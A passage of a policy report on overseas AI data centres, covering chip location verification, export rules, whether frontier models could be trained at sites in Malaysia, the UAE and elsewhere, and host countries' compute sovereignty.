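Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds over fibre, it is at most 500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. The round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre, and 13 even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in China.

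A slow response is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. Three milliseconds of unexplained delay add 300 km to the possible distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several landmarks can narrow the area, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still rates the precision as relatively low. With an error of a few hundred kilometres, the measurements can distinguish Johor from Shanghai, but not Johor from Singapore or one Johor data centre from another.

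Operators can add delay to hide a chip's position, but this would raise suspicion about a chip in Malaysia without helping to disguise one in China. Faster cables can help a smuggler only if the time limit is generous. The more serious risks are that someone takes control of a landmark server or copies a chip's secret key. The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be switched on and connected to respond. This gap is important because diversion often happens before installation.

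Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the study they drew on, by Brass and Aarne, for a total below $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the price of a single large cluster.

### Nvidia's software and the bill in Congress

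Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. Customers install it on their servers, and it reports each chip's condition and location. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia had earlier required it of Southeast Asian companies that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

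The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs worldwide, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne Nusajaya alone implies more than twice that number of chips. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for refusing. It has also given no timetable or precise method for verifying location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A company that installs its own chips in a rented hall may not count as a neocloud.

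The strength of the location evidence is also uncertain. According to NVIDIA's technical description of Fleet Intelligence, customers enrol groups of machines by site. The description does not mention measuring network delay, although press reports from December 2025 described a tool that uses it. If Fleet Intelligence relies on the site that an operator enters, its location data depend on the operator being truthful. The cryptographic check that a chip is genuine works on Blackwell and newer chips but not on H100s, which fill the older AI buildings in Johor.

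Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes that version as light regulation that would not force companies to build in tracking technology. By 4 December, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the current text would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so a company might be able to comply with an inventory system alone, without ever measuring a delay.

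### Privacy, security and sovereignty

Data centre operators have reason to worry about what tracking software reveals. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, temperature and use, which might show Nvidia how busy a customer's business is. Nvidia replies that the software can only read data and that anyone can inspect its source code. A check that measured only response delay would be less intrusive, since it needs just the chip's identity and the time it took to answer. The privacy objection to Fleet Intelligence is therefore fairly strong, but it is a weak objection to location checks in general.

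Another fear is that tracking will let someone switch chips off from abroad, or give hackers a way in. Nvidia says its software has no "kill switch", Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. That answers the first fear better than the second, because any extra software on a server gives hackers something else to attack. Nvidia and other companies also used to argue that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, which is harder to argue now that Nvidia promotes its own tool for US government audits.

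The sovereignty objection is the hardest to answer. A government that buys chips for its own AI programme may not want a foreign company or agency to have a list of its machines. Supporters can reply that the US already attaches conditions to these chips, and that a delay check is less intrusive than a visit from American inspectors. The arrangement would still be unequal, but it would be less so if the host government ran some of the landmark servers and received the same results as Washington. The Emirati company G42 is developing its own system for showing how customers use computing power, which suggests that host countries need not leave the design entirely to Nvidia.

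None of these checks identifies the user, however. If Alibaba rented chips in Johor tomorrow, every one of them would pass a location test.

### A public record for one site

A useful public record would separate the facts about a site from the inferences and date each entry. The table shows what such a record could look like for DayOne Nusajaya in early December 2026. "High" confidence means a party with direct knowledge has confirmed the entry, "medium" means physical or financial evidence supports it, and "low" means it depends mainly on assumptions.

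| Field | Current entry | Best source for improving it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | DayOne | Company filings | High |
| Operational IT power | 473 MW, probably 340–660 MW | New satellite images, grid contract | Medium |
| Average electricity use | Not public | Utility meter, through Malaysia's planned disclosure | No entry |
| Number and type of chips | About 34,000 H100s and 218,000 B300s | Import reports to Malaysia, supplier records | Low |
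| Chip owners | Not public | Supplier records, DayOne's tenants | No entry |
| Main tenants | Probably ByteDance and Oracle | DayOne's tenant list for the site | Low for this site, medium for DayOne in Malaysia |
| Chips still on site | No public check | Sample inspection or delay check | No entry |
| Final users | Not public | Cloud companies' allocation logs | No entry |
| Peak TPP available to Chinese companies | Not public | Audit of the same logs | No entry |

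Outsiders can already maintain the first two rows. Malaysia could fill in the next two once its disclosure law is in force, and could publish annual totals without revealing anything about individual customers. The rows on owners and tenants are more sensitive, but DayOne's prospectus shows that a company will disclose a lot about its customers when investors require it.

Filling in the last two rows requires an independent auditor, because no operator is likely to publish its customer list. The auditor could see the logs in confidence and publish only the date, the sites covered and one of three results: under the limit, over it with a licence, or over it without one. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors yet. Until it does, those rows should be left blank rather than filled with guesses based on megawatts or the operator's nationality.

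## Could frontier models be trained at these sites?

Once it is running, the first phase of Stargate UAE could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about two months. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor could do so in less than a month, if Epoch AI has identified its chips correctly and they can all work together. But training runs are probably much larger now, and American developers have larger sites in the United States. No company has publicly said that it trained a frontier model at any site in Southeast Asia, the Gulf, India or Brazil.

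### How long would a training run take?

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it needs. Its length follows from a simple formula:

- Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. For a very large run, 35% is a reasonable assumption.

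The right peak speed to use here is 2.5 quadrillion (2.5 × 10¹⁵) 16-bit operations per second for each GB300 chip, which is the cloud company Verda's figure without the speed-up for sparse matrices. NVIDIA lists 360 quadrillion for a rack of 72 chips, or 5 quadrillion per chip, but that appears to include the speed-up, which training rarely uses.

At 35% utilisation, 100,000 GB300s therefore perform 8.75 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days. The chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut the time to 33 days at the same utilisation. Developers usually keep some steps in a more precise format, so the actual time would probably be between 33 and 66 days.

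Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This was the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025, and developers do not publish figures for their 2026 models. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record had grown at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. This extrapolates from a single model and could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

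The 100,000 chips would need between 330 and 660 days to complete a run of that size. Few developers would wait that long, because a competitor who started later with newer chips and better methods could finish first. Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing. It says that if runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute could slow after 2027, or developers could use more chips by building clusters faster or spreading training over more clusters.

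### How do the sites compare with the largest American ones?

The table applies the same formula to Epoch AI's estimates for several sites. The shorter time in each range assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the longer one 16-bit. Both times assume that every chip on the site works on a single run.

| Site | Stage in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
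| Colossus 2, United States | Operational | 1,475,000 | 6–11 days | 57–113 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Operational | 584,000 | 14–29 days | 143–286 days |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Under construction | 253,000 | 33–66 days | 330–660 days |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | Operational | 84,000 | 99–199 days | About 3–5 years |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW | Mostly planned | 2,021,000 | 4–8 days | 41–83 days |

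That assumption is generous because a site can run many jobs at once or be divided among several users, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out. The estimate for Nusajaya is also unsettled. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the campus to have about 490,000 H100-equivalents by October, and later raised this to 584,000.

A site can fall behind the frontier quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Every site that has held the record is American. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have been the largest site in the world in the spring of 2025, after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February and before Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 in June. If it opens in December 2026, it will have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

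The full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would do better, though not for long. Epoch AI's median date for its completion is January 2028. Epoch AI assumed that work on eight more buildings would begin around the end of 2025, but its latest satellite image, from November 2025, showed no clear sign of them. By January 2028, it expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The Abu Dhabi site would start with 55% of that, and at the recent rate of growth its share of the record would fall below a quarter about eight months later.

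By then the training runs would also be larger. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run as of January 2028 would take around 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations. That would occupy all 1 GW for almost eight months, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

The gap grows more slowly in megawatts than in computing power, because part of the growth in computing power comes from more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that the power record doubles every ten months. On that trend, 200 MW of IT power was the record about two years ago. A site with 1 GW operational today would roughly match New Carlisle, the current leader at 1,037 MW, but would have half the record's power in ten months. Replacing the chips would keep an old building useful for longer, though every replacement would need US approval or an exemption.

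### Why developers prefer one site

In the simplest form of large-scale training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, works through a different batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The groups then combine their results, so that the copies stay identical, before starting the next step. One slow group or connection therefore delays all the groups.

The model is also too large for one chip, so each group of chips splits it up. The chips in a group must exchange intermediate results many times within each step, which is why Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a rack so closely. Each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, but only 100 to the network outside it. Links between cities usually provide far less per chip.

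Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters together, and each has to send the other two bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes, after every step. At 10 terabits per second in each direction, the exchange would take 1.6 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds and the chips can't do other work during the exchange, each step becomes 16% longer. At 1 terabit per second, the exchange would take 16 seconds and more than double the length of the step.

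The distance between sites matters less than the capacity of the link connecting them. Two hundred kilometres of fibre adds about 2 milliseconds to a round trip, which is negligible in a 10-second training step. The delay would slow the constant exchanges within a group of chips much more, so developers keep each group within one site.

### Has anyone trained a large model across several sites?

Google said in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest one across several data centres, which exchanged results at every step. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had used more than one data centre to train GPT-4.5. These runs show that the approach works at large scale, but neither company has published the distances between its sites or how much speed it lost. Both companies also had very good private networks.

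Microsoft has since announced a dedicated fibre network between its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin, about 1,100 km apart, so that they can train models together. The likely motive is power supply. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* says that delivering enormous amounts of power to one place is difficult, and that developers may in future spread frontier training over distant sites to avoid doing so.

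Other researchers have tried to reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before it exchanges results. DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but only with small models. If the model in the example above learned equally well this way, exchanging results once every 500 steps would reduce the slowdown from the connection to about 0.3%.

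The American company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. It reported that the chips were busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run needed about 6 × 10²² operations. Grok 4 needed roughly 8,000 times as many, so the result is encouraging but only weak evidence about a frontier run.

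Some kinds of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks and trains it on the attempts that went well. A distant site can generate the attempts with little communication beyond receiving a new copy of the model from time to time. A data centre in Johor could therefore contribute to a frontier model without doing most of the training.

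### A dispersed campus in the UAE and many buildings in Johor

After the Iranian attacks, the UAE may spread the other 4 GW of its AI campus across the country. Zanon warns that splitting clusters can reduce training performance. But the UAE is small. The mountains of Fujairah, one of the places under consideration, are only about 200 km from the first site, much closer than Microsoft's two sites are to each other. With enough fibre, a developer who knows how to train across sites would probably lose only a modest amount of performance.

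The fibre would become a weak point, since a broken link could stop a training run even if every data centre survived. A developer can protect its progress by regularly saving copies of the model elsewhere. It might then lose hours of training in an attack, but it would still have to replace the chips.

In Johor, ownership is a bigger obstacle to training a frontier model than the short distances between buildings on a campus. Nusajaya's ten buildings may not share a network, and Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown. If ByteDance fills some buildings and Oracle others, the campus contains at least two separate clusters, and neither company has the full 584,000 H100-equivalents.

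Epoch AI's figures imply that each of the four newest buildings may still hold about 75,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, one building could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 111 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or 223 days with 16-bit. These estimates assume that the buildings are filled with B300s, with no space taken up by ordinary processors.

### Who is allowed to train there?

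The published US export rules do not appear to stop an American company from training its own models abroad on chips that reached the site lawfully. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. Individual licences may set conditions on training or weights, but BIS keeps them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what Microsoft or Humain has agreed to.

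Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use them. To devote the site to a long training run, OpenAI would therefore need G42's agreement and chips that G42 or Oracle can import. Epoch AI cites reported agreements under which the two companies could acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That is enough for the first phase but far too few to fill 1 GW by 2028. The list of approved recipients has since made such quantities less important.

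A data centre can rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. With that many chips, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 60 years in 16-bit arithmetic.

### How would developers protect model weights abroad?

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in 13 minutes.

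Developers can protect a model's weights by encrypting them whenever they are stored or sent, restricting who can enter the data halls, and checking what software the servers run. Nvidia's recent chips can also keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, which makes it harder for a server's owner to read a tenant's model. A limit on outgoing traffic would slow a thief, because the weights are far larger than the answers sent to users.

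That last defence conflicts with training across sites. If two data centres in the UAE trained one model together, they would repeatedly have to exchange about as much data as the whole model contains. A data transfer limit low enough to stop theft would also stop the training, so the developer would have to secure both sites and the link between them.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, described 38 ways to attack model weights in a 2024 study. They concluded that no developer could yet stop the most capable states from stealing weights if those states made it their top priority. This applies to data centres in the United States too, but abroad, another government controls the police, the building permits and perhaps the company that owns the hardware. The UAE's national security adviser, for example, controls G42.

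Serving a model from Abu Dhabi requires keeping its finished weights there, where they could be stolen. Training there would also put an unreleased model at risk, and probably some of the developer's code and data. A cautious developer might therefore keep training at home while serving last year's model abroad.

OpenAI promises to help allies access AI "responsibly and securely", and the UAE's ambassador to Washington has spoken of new rules for doing so. Neither has published the security requirements for the site.

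### What companies say the sites are for

OpenAI describes Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could include training. But its specific claims about the UAE are mostly about serving users. It says the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half of the world's population, and that ChatGPT will be available nationwide. Distance from users affects how quickly a site can answer their questions, but makes no difference to training.

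Its partners also emphasise users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the completed Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. The ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, repeated the claim about half the world's population in May 2026 and said that the first chips had arrived (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

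American companies are sometimes much more explicit about training models at their US sites. Amazon says it has reserved all the power at New Carlisle for Anthropic to train its Claude models, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

DayOne's *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* advertises its campuses for "high-density workloads" and regional expansion, with direct connections to Singapore. Dense racks suit both training and serving models, so the description doesn't establish whether frontier models could be trained there.

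Chinese companies are the most likely to have trained large models in the region, since they reportedly went there to do so. Epoch AI estimates that training Doubao-pro, one of ByteDance's earlier models, took 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The cluster of 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned for ByteDance in Malaysia could perform that many in about ten days, and could match Grok 4's training compute in just under seven months. Nobody has shown that ByteDance trained a particular model there.

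Host countries have trained their own models, but much smaller ones. Training India's EKA-1 took about a four-hundredth as many operations as training Grok 4. Host-country companies can also use computing power abroad. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42, along with Anthropic, as a user of Lake Mariner, a data centre in New York State.

### Will slow American grids push training abroad?

Zanon argues for the UAE partly by citing the American grid, where projects with about 2,300 GW of capacity are waiting to connect. The think tank IFP considers new power the main technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters in the United States, and blames ten-year delays in permitting transmission lines and connecting power plants. A developer that can get a gigawatt sooner in Abu Dhabi has a good reason to train there.

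The size of the queue is a poor measure of the problem, because it consists mainly of power plants and batteries, many of which will never be built. American developers have also avoided waiting by generating power on site, as IFP itself recommends. xAI used mobile generators at Colossus when the local grid could not supply enough power. Meta built a gas-fired plant at its site when the utility AEP Ohio paused new connections for data centres.

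The pace of construction is better evidence, and so far it does not suggest that the UAE builds faster than the United States. Epoch AI (2025) used satellite images, permits and company disclosures for large American campuses, and found that a data centre can reach gigawatt scale within two years of the start of construction. At Stargate UAE, workers began clearing land in June 2025, and Epoch AI's forecast for the full gigawatt implies about two and a half years from then. This comparison leaves out the time American developers wait before construction starts, which is when a slow grid would delay them most.

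Developers still face obstacles at home. Epoch AI reports that work has begun at all seven of OpenAI's American Stargate sites, early enough to finish by 2029. It also says that financing and equipment will be hard to secure at this scale. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned further data centres, and residents oppose the site in Michigan. OpenAI also pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took over that capacity, so it stayed in the United States.

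If electricity in the United States does become too scarce, developers could start by moving the work of answering users to sites abroad. That would free capacity at home for training and put computing closer to foreign customers, without exposing unreleased models.

### Prospects in each region

Southeast Asia has the most capable hardware today. An American tenant with several connected buildings at Nusajaya, in Johor, could train a model of Grok 4's size and would need no licence for its own chips. It would have little reason to train there if it had a larger site at home. Chinese companies had a much stronger reason, because they could not lawfully import the best chips into China, but they now need a licence for any cluster that would be useful for training such a model. Oracle's site on Batam is large enough to train substantial models, though no longer the largest ones.

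In the UAE, a training run the size of Grok 4's should become possible in 2027. OpenAI has the expertise and a legal route to the chips, but the computing capacity will more likely be used mainly to serve users. Emirati developers are more likely than OpenAI to train their main models there, since they have fewer alternatives. Using a tenth of the first phase's capacity, G42 could train a model of Doubao-pro's size in 33 days.

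Saudi Arabia is further behind. The 6,000 B300s that Humain plans to install first would take 1.7 to 3.4 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The first 100 MW at Oxagon is not due until late 2027, and could hold roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents if its chips are as efficient as those Epoch AI expects at Stargate UAE. That would be about 6% of the computing capacity expected at the largest American site by then.

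India's best prospect for training is Google's campus at Visakhapatnam. Google will control the chips and has trained models across several data centres before. But the first phase is due in August 2028 at the earliest, and Epoch AI projects that Google's Goodnight site in Texas will have about 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027. Reliance's first chips at Jamnagar could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in four to seven months if they really equal 75,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. However, Reliance bought them to run finished models. The 45,000 subsidised chips are spread over several providers and cities, so they are better suited to many small projects than to one large training run.

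Brazil is the least likely of these places to train a frontier model soon. TikTok's 200 MW of IT power at Pecém would be enough for a large run, but the site is still under construction, nobody has said which chips it will use, and its stated purpose is to support TikTok's services. The public supercomputer would need at least three and a half years to repeat Grok 4's training, even if the government spent the whole budget on chips.

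## Does hosting data centres give a country compute of its own?

Hosting a data centre gives a government legal power over the site, but usually no right to use the chips inside it. Of the countries discussed here, India and the UAE come closest to having compute of their own. Indian companies can import advanced chips without a destination-based US licence, and the UAE's G42 is on the US government's approved list. Both countries still rely mainly on chips designed by American companies.

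Governments often call this goal compute sovereignty. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers". Most host countries are much closer to interdependence.

### What could a host gain?

Jurisdiction is the most certain gain, because a data centre in Johor is subject to Malaysian law whoever owns it. Other governments can also claim authority over the same site. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a legal claim gives a government control only if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates. Malaysia's trade ministry, for example, did not know in November which Chinese customers its data centres served.

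Domestic ownership of the chips is less common. G42, Humain, YTL Power and the private companies in the IndiaAI Mission own chips or plan to, but American cloud companies and TikTok will mostly own the chips they use. A national owner may also prefer foreign customers. Humain, for example, has set aside 50 MW of its 84 MW plan with Nvidia for one American company.

Brazil's Redata tax scheme is the clearest example of a reserved share, with at least 10% of capacity set aside for the Brazilian market. AMRO lists the conditions for Malaysia's main tax incentives as paid-up capital, capital spending, full-time local employees, support for local suppliers, and the use of automation and green technology. A company can meet all of these without providing any computing power to Malaysians.

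Neither country's main conditions give domestic users priority in a shortage. A government could perhaps use emergency powers to order an operator to serve them first. But American suppliers would then have good reason to stop deliveries, so such an order might work only once.

Hosts also hope for skills and tax revenue. Malaysia has the best figures on both, and they are modest.

### Who hosts the compute, and who owns it?

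Researchers at Oxford have made two censuses of the AI computing power that large cloud companies rent to the public. The first, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), lists the cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres that a provider offers as one location. The paper records which of five Nvidia chips each region offered, and uses interviews with ten experts to help explain the pattern.

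The study found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of them offered any of the chips, and 49 of those were in China or the United States. The study calls countries with A100s or H100s, which suit training, the "Compute North". Countries with only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models, are the "Compute South", and those with none of the chips are the "Compute Desert".

| Country, October 2023 | Cloud regions | Regions with GPUs | Best chip available |
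|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | A100 |
| India | 9 | 3 | A100 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | V100 |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 | V100 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | V100 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | V100 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | V100 |
| UAE | 3 | 0 | None |

The census records whether a region offers a chip, but not how many it has, so a region with eight A100s counts as much as one with 8,000. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. It became outdated quickly. The UAE was in the Compute Desert at the time of the census, but is now finishing a site meant for 100,000 GB300s.

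Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) added three European providers in the second census, which covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market. They divided sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. According to IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training.

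Far fewer countries qualify at the second level, where only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres run by their own companies. At the third level, nearly every country depends on Nvidia, which supplied most of the chips.

The second result is weaker evidence about the Gulf and India than it seems, because the census covered only nine American, Chinese and European companies and so could not have found an Indian or Emirati owner. The researchers acknowledge that they left out smaller local providers, which would include G42's cloud business, Humain, Yotta and YTL Power.

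The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since automated the count. The OECD's paper *AI compute* describes a system that queries seven cloud providers and grades each "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region, by the best chip on offer. The system still doesn't record how many chips each zone has, so growth in the number of regions is weak evidence of growth in AI compute. S&P Global (2026) counted 16 cloud regions in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in February, up from seven in 2021, but some may hold few AI chips.

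Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, American companies had 56% of the value and domestic companies had 19%. The researchers could not identify the operator for the other 25%, so the domestic share could be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

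These figures are rough. The team first searched for each country's "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured well-known American companies. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE or Humain existed. The general finding is still plausible, because foreign companies are behind many of the largest projects in all four regions.

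### Does hosting give a government leverage?

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that hosting data centres does give a country compute of its own, because even a small state can enforce its laws on equipment in its territory. For example, a government could require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before allowing a training run. If the country only had chips for running models, not training them, it could still decide which AI systems operated there. Lehdonvirta has compared countries that produce computing power to oil producers, whose control of a critical resource gives them outsized influence.

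Host governments control things that developers need. Johor has rejected data centre applications over their use of resources, and Malaysia intends to charge operators for electricity they reserve but don't use. But so far, governments have mainly used this power to protect electricity and water supplies. Brazil did ask for a share of the computing capacity, but had to offer a tax break in return.

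A host's bargaining position also changes once a data centre is built. A developer that dislikes the terms in Johor can consider Batam or Thailand before construction, but it can't move the building afterwards. However, Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utilities make up only about a third of the cost of an AI data centre. The rest is mostly servers, which the owner can remove, though it may need US permission to send them elsewhere.

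The comparison with oil fails here because an oil state already owns its oil, while a country that hosts data centres has to import the chips, their most valuable part, and import new ones when those become outdated.

A host country with strict rules would probably lose training jobs first and keep the services its own population uses. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers could usually send training jobs to American data centres without much loss of performance.

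### Or does it deepen dependence?

CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* warns that countries relying on foreign companies for AI can find their access "conditioned, restricted, or revoked" when politics change. The November 2026 rule, for example, gave buyers in Malaysia and Brazil four days between its announcement and the start of the licence requirement. Because companies headquartered in the US are exempt, the rule also pushes ownership of new chips towards them.

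American suppliers offer to solve the problem with "sovereign" products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examined such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concluded that they often change the form of a country's dependence instead of ending it. Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries by June 2026. Often a local telecoms company runs the machines and keeps the data in the country, but the chips and much of the software are still Nvidia's.

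Some of these products give customers more control. Microsoft lets a government keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud, so the company can't read the data. But holding the keys doesn't guarantee that the service will continue. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that they could receive one.

The case against hosting is weaker if the alternative is having no data centres at all. A country without them has to rent computing power from abroad, most likely from American companies, which the World Bank estimates account for 87% of global cloud computing exports. Hosting does not make such a country more dependent on Nvidia, but the country does risk building power stations and lending money for data centres whose tenants the US government may later exclude. Malaysia is more exposed to this risk than India because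 Chinese companies have reserved so much of Malaysia's unbuilt capacity.

### Tools for changing the balance

Brazil's capacity quota had produced no computing time by mid-November, because companies could not yet use Redata. India's subsidy is easier to direct at particular users because the government approves each project. However, the subsidy costs public money, and many of the chips appear to be idle.

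State-backed operators have done better at obtaining chips. The deals that opened the way for Humain and G42 to buy them in 2025 came with strict security and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). These companies give their governments a say over who uses the chips. But they also want to export computing power, so citizens and local start-ups have to compete with foreign customers for it.

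A data embassy is a site in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, agreed in 2017 to keep copies of its critical government data in Luxembourg, under Estonian jurisdiction. Monaco followed in 2021. Legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa uses Estonia's case to argue that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026).

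In the Gulf, data embassies have become a way to attract foreign customers. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would create three types of hub, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. In some types, the guest country would keep full autonomy, while in others Saudi courts could assist foreign courts. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the draft as not enacted.

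G42 launched its own scheme for foreign governments in January 2026. G42 (2026) compares sovereignty to "a flag that travels with a workload" and says that agreements between governments settle whose law applies. At the time, the company was still discussing the scheme with potential partners (Dayanand, *G42 unveils Digital Embassies to let nations deploy AI with full control*).

A data embassy is an odd way for a host country to gain sovereignty, because the host earns money by giving up jurisdiction. The guest country gets legal protection but remains dependent in other ways. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* calls the trend "sovereignty washing", since even Estonia relied on foreign technology companies and the Saudi plans depend on Nvidia, Google and Oracle. A treaty also can't prevent physical attacks, such as Iran's on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

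Chips from other suppliers would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but many of the alternatives are American too. LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, has 11,912 GPUs from AMD, which is subject to the same US export controls. Huawei is the main non-American option. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The US government had warned the week before that using Ascend chips could violate its export rules. A country that chooses Huawei may therefore put its supply of Nvidia chips at risk.

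### Costs and benefits in Malaysia

AMRO's study is the most useful official account of what a host country gives and receives. It projects that Malaysian data centre capacity will grow from about 1 GW at the end of 2025 to 3–4 GW in 2029.

| | AMRO's estimate |
|---|---|
| Water | 4.2 million litres a day per 100 MW, as much as 10,000 people use |
| Permanent jobs | 30–50 at most data centres |
| Domestic share of value added from construction and equipment | About 30% |
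| Domestic share of value added from operating costs | About 70% |
| Tax relief for new companies | 60% or 100% of capital spending, or a tax rate of 10% or 15% |

At that rate, 3–4 GW would need as much water as 300,000–400,000 people, unless operators choose cooling systems that use less. Malaysia's 55 operational data centres would have only about 1,700–2,800 permanent jobs in total. More people work in construction, where data centre contracts reached a record RM18.2 billion (US$4.4 billion) in 2026, according to The Business Times. Maintaining and upgrading the sites also creates jobs at vendors. Skilled workers are scarce, partly because many Malaysians work in Singapore.

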